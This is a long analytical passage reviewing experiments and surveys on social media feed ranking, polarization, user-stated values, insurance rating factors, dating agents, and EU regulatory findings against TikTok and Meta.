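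In the summer of 2023, a few months after the company first published its ranking code, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Within each group, they compared people assigned to keep their feed with people assigned to switch, which let them measure the effects of turning ranking on and of turning it off separately.

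| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to Republican issues | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. People who switched ranking on scored 42.5% on this measure, compared with 37.8% for those who stayed on the chronological feed. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, though the margins of error are wide (the 4.7-point difference could be as low as 0.7 or as high as 8.7). None of the effects of switching off is significant, even though about three times as many people took part in that comparison.

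After seven weeks of ranked posts, people held somewhat more conservative opinions about the news, but a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (dislike of the other side) hardly changed in either direction.

The researchers attribute the difference between switching ranking on and switching it off to the accounts that people follow. Some participants ran a browser program that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts by political activists made up 27.3% of the ranked feeds and 21.5% of the chronological ones. Posts by news organizations made up 11.3% of the ranked feeds and 26.7% of the chronological ones. The ranked feeds also contained more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher. People who had switched ranking on then began to follow additional conservative activists, but not additional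 liberal ones.

If a user turns ranking on in July, follows three activists it recommends, and turns it off in September, the activists' posts will still appear in the user's chronological feed. Consistent with this, the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. Years of ranking may likewise have influenced the chronological feeds of Meta's participants.

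This account is plausible but not fully tested, because nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and more educated than other users, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences like these and got similar results, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

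### Reordering a feed in the browser

To test a ranking that no company offers, researchers can ask participants to install a browser extension, a small program that changes how websites appear. The process takes a few seconds:

1. The participant opens X on a computer, and X sends a batch of ranked posts to the browser.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends the text to the researchers' server.
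3. A model on that server scores the posts, and the server returns them in a new order.
4. The browser displays the new order.

Researchers can use the extension without X's cooperation or knowledge. But it can't change the feed in a phone app, and it can only reorder the posts the platform has sent, unless researchers supply others. It also delays the feed, so researchers impose the same delay on the comparison group.

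*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used this method on X in the summer of 2024. The results were published in Science the following year. The researchers targeted posts that express hostility to the other party or to democracy. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgment of politicized facts. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

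The 1,256 participants each spent ten days in the study, and the researchers left their feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and the treatment group saw 23% more.

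Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer on average, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible range for each estimate only just excludes zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). But chance is a less convincing explanation for both results because opposite treatments had opposite effects. Most participants also didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

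People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) in short surveys inside the feed. This effect had disappeared by the final survey, in which people looked back over the week. The researchers asked about feelings toward the other party only a day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the extra warmth lasted longer.

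Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people used X, but this isn't strong evidence that a company could show fewer hostile posts without losing engagement. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, while their comparison group liked 4.96%. The difference could easily be due to chance in a study this small, but a real drop of a sixth would matter to a business that depends on engagement.

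### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these browser experiments. Jonathan Stray invited researchers to compete by proposing rankings that might improve relations between political opponents. Expert judges helped choose three, and the organizers added two of their own. The team tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, randomly assigning 9,386 people to one of the new rankings or to a comparison group that kept the platforms' own.

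Several of the rankings promote bridging content, meaning posts that people on both sides of a political divide are expected to value. The table shows effects on affective polarization and users' reported experiences in standard deviations, and effects on time spent on X in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | Reported experiences | Time on X |
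|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042\* | −0.016 | +0.48\* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064\* | +0.36\* |
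| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51\* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044\* | −0.068\* | +0.19 |
| All five combined | | −0.027\* | −0.038\* | +0.32\* |

The first two rankings differ only in their scoring formula. Uprank Bridging uses the average of a post's scores for six positive qualities. The second ranking subtracts from this average half of the post's score for divisive rhetoric, such as stereotyping and fearmongering, and half of its score for toxicity. Suppose post A scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for divisive rhetoric and 0.1 for toxicity, while post B scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Uprank Bridging puts B first. The second ranking puts A first, with 0.45 to B's 0.20. A personal story that ends by blaming the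 other party could do well under the first formula and badly under the second.

Diverse Approval fits the definition of bridging content most directly, but it had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The experiment was too small to distinguish the five rankings, so this doesn't show that the idea fails. The researchers also didn't systematically check whether the language model correctly guessed what Republicans and Democrats value. Still, the evidence that these rankings reduce polarization comes mostly from those that added reliable news or combined bridging with less toxicity.

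The overall effect is very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the five treatment groups would be less polarized than one from the comparison group about 51 times in 100. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Stray and colleagues equate this to reversing two and a half years of rising polarization. But the 1.5-degree change on its own is significant only at the 10% level, and the combined index, which also includes questions about friendships, is better evidence.

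They also compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's is a rise in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a fall in the gap between warmth toward one's own party and warmth toward the other, which can also come from cooler feelings toward one's own. The estimates in Stray's experiment suggest that both changes contributed, though neither is statistically significant separately.

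#### Time, experiences and knowledge

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X, where participants averaged about three minutes a day. Stray says in his blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team doesn't know why. Stafford speculates in *Another algorithm is possible* that X had made its feed so infuriating that people found the new rankings a relief. He also points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the title of Stray's paper.

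The headline rise in time spent on X also seems to describe only two of the five rankings. On every platform, the published results for time are almost identical for all five rankings combined and for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who started at the same time, and the other three rankings began about a month later than the start date it uses for most of the comparison group. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X would be only about 0.13 minutes, and under Diverse Approval, time on X fell by half a minute.

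Participants' experiences got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had recently learned something useful on each platform, felt a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and political news can be unpleasant to read. The designers of Add News hoped it would increase knowledge, but it didn't make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. Well-being, empathy for the other party and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

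Before the experiment, the researchers registered ten main outcomes, and they found significant effects on three: polarization, experiences and active time. If the rankings had no effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 40%, and of three or more about 1%. The rankings therefore almost certainly did something. The fall in polarization is the least secure of the three results. Its published error margin implies that chance alone would produce an effect that large about 2% of the time, which would not meet the 0.5% threshold of a strict correction for ten tests, though the worsening of experiences would.

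#### Who stayed, and on which devices

More than 250,000 people began the screening survey. About 17,000 installed the extension, and many of them soon removed it. The 9,386 participants are those who completed a survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025, after three to four months of using the new rankings. Dropout rates were similar in all the groups, so the comparison is probably fair. But the results come from people willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months in return for $5 a survey, and 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

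The extension also worked only on computers, so what people saw on their phones did not change. To qualify, people had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of the rankings, because it would also reach phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently.

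The last of these reasons has some support from the leaked Facebook papers, in which political parties reported that they had become more negative to suit the 2018 feed. But writers also learn to exploit a ranking formula, and if it rewards personal stories and a respectful tone, some will write misleading posts in that style. They have no reason to do this for a browser experiment with a few thousand scattered users, so such an experiment can't show how large the problem would be. Members of Stray's team are now building feeds that anyone will be able to use on Bluesky, another social network.

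### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published by the University of Warwick, found that removing toxic posts from a feed can do harm. For six weeks, an extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that a model predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive people out of a discussion.

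Among participants whose toxic posts were hidden from their feeds, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with people who still saw toxic posts, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers expected that hiding any posts might have some effect, so they hid a similar number at random for part of the comparison group. This had no detectable effect on mental health, which suggests that the toxic posts themselves mattered.

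Loneliness may explain the harm. People who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds reported feeling lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds came more from ordinary people than from celebrities and organizations. Even a rude post can keep a user in touch with a friend or relative. Among the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation, most came from the user's own side. The loneliness explanation is less certain than the main result, because the experiment didn't assign loneliness at random and the researchers added the question about it partway through the study.

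This experiment was small. 1,394 people enrolled, and the main analysis covers the 664 who answered the six-week survey and used the extension. Dropout was unrelated to treatment, and the result was similar during the 2024 election campaign and outside it. Even so, the experiment needs to be repeated before a platform acts on the result.

This result also doesn't fit easily with the other experiments. Piccardi and colleagues found less anger and sadness when hostile posts were moved down, and the Stray team's ranking that demoted toxic posts had no detectable effect on well-being. The Stray team's estimate is precise enough that a harm of 0.15 standard deviations looks unlikely. The results may differ because people who keep scrolling can still reach a post that was moved down, but not one that was hidden. The surveys were also different. Stray's team asked how often people had felt cheerful,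 calm or rested, while the Warwick survey covered clinical symptoms. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them.

### Why the results differ

The difference between turning the feed algorithm on and turning it off could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinion and the Meta studies didn't. It can't explain why the browser experiments reduced polarization, because neither switch affected polarization on X.

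A more likely explanation is how precisely the researchers changed the feed. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. Facebook users who switched to it saw less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy sources. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one kind of post and left the rest unchanged.

A long experiment can also give participants little exposure to the altered feed. Piccardi's participants had to use X through the browser, where they averaged 44 minutes a day (the median was 19). In Stray's experiment, use on the treated browsers averaged about eight and a half minutes a day across all three platforms. Someone who looks at an altered feed for a few minutes and then uses the ordinary one on a phone has received a weak treatment, even after four months.

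Platform and year probably matter too. X's ranking in 2023 promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and a feed that promoted both equally might not have changed average opinions. Late 2020 was an unusual period for Facebook because of its emergency measures. In Stray's experiment, the estimated effect on polarization was smaller, and no longer significant, among people who had not used X in the weeks before the experiment. That may mean the rankings affected polarization mainly on X, but the two estimates are too close together to be sure.

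An experiment's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. A feed would probably change people's opinions about an investigation or a war that is new to them more easily than their support for a party, which many have held for decades. Stray's ten main outcomes didn't include opinions on policy, so his rankings could have changed those undetected. Gauthier and colleagues would have reported no political effect of X's ranking if they had measured only partisanship and polarization.

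### Whether less polarization is better

Random assignment can show that a ranking narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, but not that this was an improvement. Suppose someone rates their own party at 70 degrees and the other at 30. The gap falls from 40 to 38 if they warm to the other party by 2 degrees or cool toward their own by 2 degrees. It also falls if they lose interest in politics and feel little about either party. Polarization scores don't distinguish between these changes, although most people would.

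Those who want less polarization argue that it reduces tolerance, makes compromise harder and weakens support for democratic rules. Stray and colleagues cite research for these claims, but acknowledge that other scholars have found little evidence linking polarization to undemocratic attitudes or political violence. Their experiment narrowed the gap but did not significantly change support for violence. A voter who believes that the other party threatens their rights might add that coldness is the right response, and that a company shouldn't try to change how they feel. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to end it. That aim is reasonable, but a feeling thermometer doesn't measure whether people argue constructively.

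Add News reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but worsened reported experiences by 0.068. Although both effects are in the same unit, the data don't show how much unpleasantness a slightly friendlier electorate would justify. The ranking that combined bridging with less toxicity avoids most of this difficulty, since it reduced polarization with no clear decline in experiences. Researchers would still have to ask its users whether they would choose it.

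The shift on X raises a similar problem. A conservative may be glad that the ranked feed made people more concerned about crime and immigration, and a liberal may be alarmed. If an opposite shift would have reversed these reactions, they are little help in judging the feed. But people of both parties could accept a narrower standard, such as that a feed should not push its users' politics in one direction without their knowledge. X's feed in 2023 did badly by that standard, as would a feed that had moved the same users to the left.

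## Surveys and tools that ask people what they value

Randomized experiments can measure how a feed affects people, but researchers have to ask people whether they want those effects. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 American Twitter users about individual posts from their own feeds. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2025.

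### Twitter users' ratings of their own feeds

Each participant installed a browser extension, which collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated these posts, about twenty each, in a random order that mixed the two feeds. For each post, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported what they felt, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

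The table shows how posts from the ranked feed differed from those in the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17). Readers may misjudge hostility because of their own politics, but the results were similar when the AI model GPT-4 rated the same posts.

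Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed. But in a survey by Milli and colleagues, users preferred its posts only slightly overall, and liked its political posts less than the ones they would have seen without ranking.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. They scored each post 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side.

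Suppose a Democrat is shown twenty posts, including three that attack Democrats and three that attack Republicans. She rejects the posts attacking Democrats and welcomes those attacking Republicans. A feed built from her answers has half as many hostile posts, all attacking Republicans.

A small change to how the formula breaks ties helped. With only three possible scores, many posts tie. If a reader says yes to fourteen posts, for example, four of them have to be left out. The researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead favored posts without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side's posts. So a company could follow users' answers and still apply a value of its own to break ties.

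Ranking posts by what people say they want doesn't always favor their own group. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may be biased by race on impulse and correct for it when they think, but may still dislike the other political party after reflection.

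The researchers built the simulated feed from only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform could search millions of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The researchers recruited participants through a site for paid online work, and these participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

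### Stated values and the posts X amplifies

No platform can ask every user about every post. Researchers can instead ask people once about their values and then look for those values in posts. Two recent projects use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which researchers have tested in many countries. It contains 19 values in four groups:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, novelty, pleasure |
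| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, security of society, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as caring and equality, come from similar motives, while those on opposite sides, such as tradition and independent thought, tend to conflict.

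*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values of 715 American users with the posts in their two X feeds in the fall of 2024. The accounts people followed tended to post things that matched their values, but the ranking was more likely to amplify posts that didn't.

Replies seem to be the main reason. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and X's ranking appeared to learn a lot from those replies. The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats argue with that content more often.

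Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the feed no longer works this way. He said X had given predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost," and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code X published in August raises that weight from 5 to 20, which is a fourfold increase. Someone would have to repeat the study on the new feed to check the effect.

### A feed with nineteen sliders

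Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a tool that reorders X's feed by the same 19 values. GPT-4o, a model that can read text and images, scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the tool adds up the products:

score = w₁ × (caring in the post) + w₂ × (tradition in the post) + …

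Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.25 and power −0.5. A post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power scores 4 − 1 = 3. A post rated 1 for caring and 6 for tradition scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and ranks lower. If the user raises the weight of tradition to 0.5, the second post scores 4 and ranks higher.

The formula is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, but the user sets the weights. A post that mocks tradition gets a 0 for tradition, the same as a post that has nothing to do with it, so a traditional user can't use that slider to rank the mockery lower. A useful post that expresses none of the 19 values also always scores 0, so it ranks below any post that expresses a value the user likes.

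The researchers checked the scoring on 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. GPT-4o's scores differed from the human consensus by an average of 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, while individual raters differed from the consensus of the others by 1.07 points. The model is therefore about as good as a person at judging which values a post expresses, but people themselves differ by about a point.

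In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The tool then reordered each person's X feed by one of their top values, and the person tried to tell the reordered feed from X's original ranking. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was about 90% for caring and 62% for independent action. For respect it was 47%, no better than chance, but only 17 people were tested on that value.

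In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider correctly identified their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 61.5% of the time. If people either recognized their feed or guessed, those who moved more than one slider recognized it in only 23% of trials. Detailed control may be less useful than it looks, because most users couldn't tell whether the feed matched their settings.

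Both experiments tested whether people could recognize the reordered feed, not whether they liked it better or would keep using it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say that finding out would require a longer study.

In the first experiment, the questionnaire put independent thought among the tested top values of 84 of the 141 people and equality among those of 55. Wealth was among the tested top values of 8 people, and power of 4. Some of these answers are probably aspirational, since few people like to tell a researcher that they want power. In the second experiment, 47 people could move all 19 sliders, and their settings mostly agreed with their questionnaire answers (an average correlation of 0.39). But they had filled in the questionnaire just beforehand, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

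X's own ranking showed these 47 people mostly posts about pleasure and novelty. Their reordered feeds had many more posts about caring for others and about independence, and only a few more about status or stability. The other project's researchers report in an article published by Stuff, a South African technology site, that X is most likely to amplify posts about tradition, rules and the safety of society. The two results are compatible, because the first describes which posts are most common in the ranked feed and the second describes which posts the ranking makes more common. If pleasure makes up 40% of posts in both of a user's feeds and tradition rises from 2% in the chronological feed to 4% in the ranked one, X has amplified tradition even though pleasure is still far more common.

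The reordered feeds put about 53% of pairs of posts in the same order as X did, barely more than the 50% expected from a random shuffle. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes too far, because their tool ignores topic, freshness and friendship, so its order would differ from almost any ordinary ranking, including a good one.

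Feeds like this could also become echo chambers. Epstein calls this "very scary and dark," and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each user can adjust their feed. For example, a platform could show every user at least as many posts about tradition as the tenth percentile of all users sees, so that someone who set tradition to −1 would still see some.

### Which rating factors Americans accept

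*Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,095 American adults which data insurers and lenders could fairly use. Respondents read that a car insurer planned to use 16 kinds of data to set prices or refuse cover, and that its analysis had shown each kind to predict claims. They rated how fair it was to use each kind, then did the same for a lender. The table shows how many people considered each use somewhat or very fair.

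| Data | Car insurer | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| How hard a person brakes, accelerates and turns | 50% | Not asked |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |
| Where a person drives, or at what time | About 30% | Not asked |

Most people therefore reject the principle that insurers can fairly use any data that predict claims. ORCAA's view that customers find a factor fairer if they can control it is at best partly right, because grocery purchases, web browsing and social media posts, all of which people choose, ranked at the bottom with race and sex.

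People who approved of a factor mostly said it made sense as a predictor of future claims. People who disapproved most often objected that it lumped together people who deserve different treatment. One respondent wrote about night driving: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." Respondents raised this objection less often about hard braking, although a careful driver may also brake hard to avoid a child.

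Many factors divide the public. For the device that records braking and turning, 20% of respondents chose "very fair" and 19% "very unfair," so an insurer could claim public approval with about as much justification as a critic could claim disapproval.

Kiviat points out that telling people the data were predictive probably made them more favorable. The survey also left out who would pay more and who less if insurers stopped using a factor, an issue that mattered a great deal when lawmakers and voters considered credit scores.

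### How lawmakers judged credit scores

Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) follows the debate over credit-based insurance scores through more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings. Insurers began using the scores in the early 1990s, and within a few years most regulators accepted that they predicted claims. Insurers thought this should settle the matter, but regulators and legislators of both parties wanted to know why the scores predicted claims.

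Industry representatives answered that careless people both miss payments and drive badly. Some officials proposed another explanation: people who are short of money have lower scores, and they also make claims for damage that richer drivers would pay for themselves. Suppose two drivers each have one accident that leaves a $600 dent, and each has a $200 deductible. The poorer one claims $400 from the insurer, while the richer one pays for the whole repair to avoid a higher premium next year. The District of Columbia's regulator later gave a similar explanation for its racial gap.

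Unlike insurers, the lawmakers cared which explanation was right, because they were willing to charge people more for being irresponsible but not for being poor. They also asked how people had ended up with low scores. One Michigan legislator described grandparents who had little credit history because they had paid cash for everything, and thought it absurd to charge them more for avoiding debt.

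Lawmakers' usual remedy was a list of exceptions. A model law that 29 states adopted in whole or in part requires insurers to make allowances for "extraordinary life circumstances," including serious illness, divorce, the death of a spouse and three months of involuntary unemployment. These exceptions distinguish between people whom the score treats as the same, but customers can be left to request them. Under a bill described in the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5409* (2021), insurers would have to make reasonable exceptions only for customers who wrote to them.

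A list of personal misfortunes also does little about differences between groups. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that more than a quarter of the African Americans in its sample had scores in the lowest tenth. The legislators' association that wrote the model law discussed the effect on minorities and people with low incomes and decided not to address it.

Outright bans on using credit scores to price insurance mostly failed, because someone would have to make up the lost premiums. In 2006, polls suggested that Oregon's voters would pass a ban. Insurers spent $5 million on a campaign arguing that people with good credit should not have to subsidize people with bad credit, and the voters rejected the measure. Kiviat observes that lawmakers readily agreed that some people with low scores didn't deserve to pay more, but hardly anyone argued that some people with high scores didn't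 deserve their lower premiums.

*Pricing Protection*, a working paper on home insurance, finds that homeowners with low credit scores pay 24% more than those with high scores for identical coverage. It also finds that during Washington State's brief ban on credit-based pricing, which a court overturned, homeowners with low scores paid about $175 a year less and those with high scores about $100 more. A pollster could describe the same policy in two ways, by asking whether insurers should stop charging people extra for bad credit, or whether people with good credit should pay $100 more so that others can pay $175 less. Oregon's experience suggests that the two questions would get quite different answers.

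### Sending a dating agent and receiving one

Questions about dating have a similar problem, since what one user wants may annoy another. Dating companies are starting to offer agents, AI programs that chat with matches on a user's behalf. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a survey of 2,617 active users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, most of whom answered in Russian. The survey showed them mock-ups of an agent and asked how they would feel about it talking to a potential partner for them, and about someone else's agent replying to them.

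About 41% were more willing to send an agent than to deal with one, while only 2% were more willing to deal with one than to send one. Another 36% rejected both. In one group, made up of about a quarter of users, nearly everyone wanted, or might want, to try an agent of their own, but only 10% would definitely talk to someone else's.

Leshchikova and colleagues used the answers to estimate what would happen if the platform paired senders and recipients at random. The table shows their stricter estimates, which count only firm answers, converted to numbers per 1,000 such pairs.

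| Rule | Agents that make contact | Recipient would engage | Recipient wouldn't, or only might |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 380 | 44 | 336 |
| Only people fairly likely to accept an agent may send one | About 170 | 20 | About 150 |
| Agents may contact only the most receptive quarter of users | 95 | 37 | 58 |

The second rule leaves the share of unwelcome contacts unchanged because it restricts only senders. The third keeps most of the welcome contacts and removes more than four fifths of the unwelcome ones. It applies the idea behind reciprocal recommendation to how people make contact as well as whom they meet. It would matter most for women, who were less willing than men to receive an agent and would probably receive more of them.

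The wording of the two questions may have exaggerated the difference. People asked about sending could answer "I want to try it," which commits them to little, while people asked about receiving could choose "weird – only want a real person," which almost encourages people to refuse. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest an experiment that keeps the wording the same and varies only the role. Wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the gap's true size is uncertain. Nobody surveyed had dealt with a real agent, and people may change their minds once they have.

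### People who are affected but not asked

Unlike the feed studies, the dating survey asked the same people about both sides of an exchange. Milli and colleagues asked readers whether they wanted to see a hostile post, but did not ask the people it attacked, who may not even use Twitter. If 90 of 100 readers enjoy a post that insults a small religious group, a feed that follows stated preferences will promote it. But the dating survey reached only active users who responded to a prompt in the app, so it missed anyone who had already left because of unwanted messages.

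A representative survey like Kiviat's includes people who don't buy car insurance, but it gives everyone's answer equal weight, so night-shift workers could be outvoted by people who sleep at night and have never thought about the question. Hearings on credit scores gave the people affected a better chance to be heard. Customers with low scores, or none, testified in person, and officials could question the insurers' executives before deciding. None of the surveys let respondents hear from others whom a practice would affect, or change their answers afterwards.

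Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite proposals to give decisions about content to juries drawn from a community, which could allow for both. They themselves suggest limiting each user's settings to a range set by all users, which would protect some variety in what people see. But a platform that calculated the range from its own users would still leave out people who don't use it.

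## Who has judged these systems, and who should

People whom a survey leaves out can sometimes take a complaint to a court or a regulator. Courts and regulators in Europe and the United States have ruled on feeds, insurance premiums and suggested contacts. They can make a company hand over its own research, which few outsiders can do, so their decisions are useful evidence. But they can only apply existing law, so a jury that finds that a company misled its customers has not decided whether its feed agrees with anyone's values.

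### The European Commission on TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to judge themselves first. Every year, they must assess whether their services create "systemic risks," including risks to minors, public health and users' physical and mental well-being (Article 34). They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Article 35). The European Commission, the EU's executive, then checks their work. It can demand internal documents and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

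The European Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on the app's design on February 6, 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender system as addictive features. Officials studied TikTok's risk reports and internal data, reviewed the research and interviewed experts on behavioral addiction. They concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender system.

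Some of these signs are better evidence than others. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, someone who opens an app often presumably expects to benefit. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that people open TikTok about eight times a day and spend an average of 137 minutes on it, up from 27 in 2019. Either a better feed or a more habit-forming one could produce these numbers. Heavy use by 13-year-olds at two in the morning is stronger evidence, because few people would defend it on reflection, and the 13-year-olds probably wouldn't either.

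TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine depends on whose turnover counts. Stokel-Walker applies the 6% to TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, for a maximum of about $11 billion. Negreiro and Anaç apply it to TikTok's own turnover, which they put at over €30 billion, for a maximum of about €2 billion.

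On July 10, 2026, the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook, and this time it asked for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system. Slaughter and May, a law firm that advises businesses, objects that the DSA neither defines nor prohibits addictive design. It also argues that the whole purpose of a recommender system is to engage users with relevant posts, and that a redesign could hurt creators, advertisers and small businesses. It thinks the Commission should have waited for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law that would cover addictive design.

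The objection about definitions is weaker than it sounds, because a workplace safety law can cover a dangerous machine without naming it, and Article 34 does name mental well-being. But the firm has a point about vagueness. If Meta halved the weight on predicted replies, its feed would be less engagement-oriented, but nobody could tell from the DSA whether that was enough.

The European Commission issued a further finding on November 6. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns "rabbit holes," in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. TikTok replied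 that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see.

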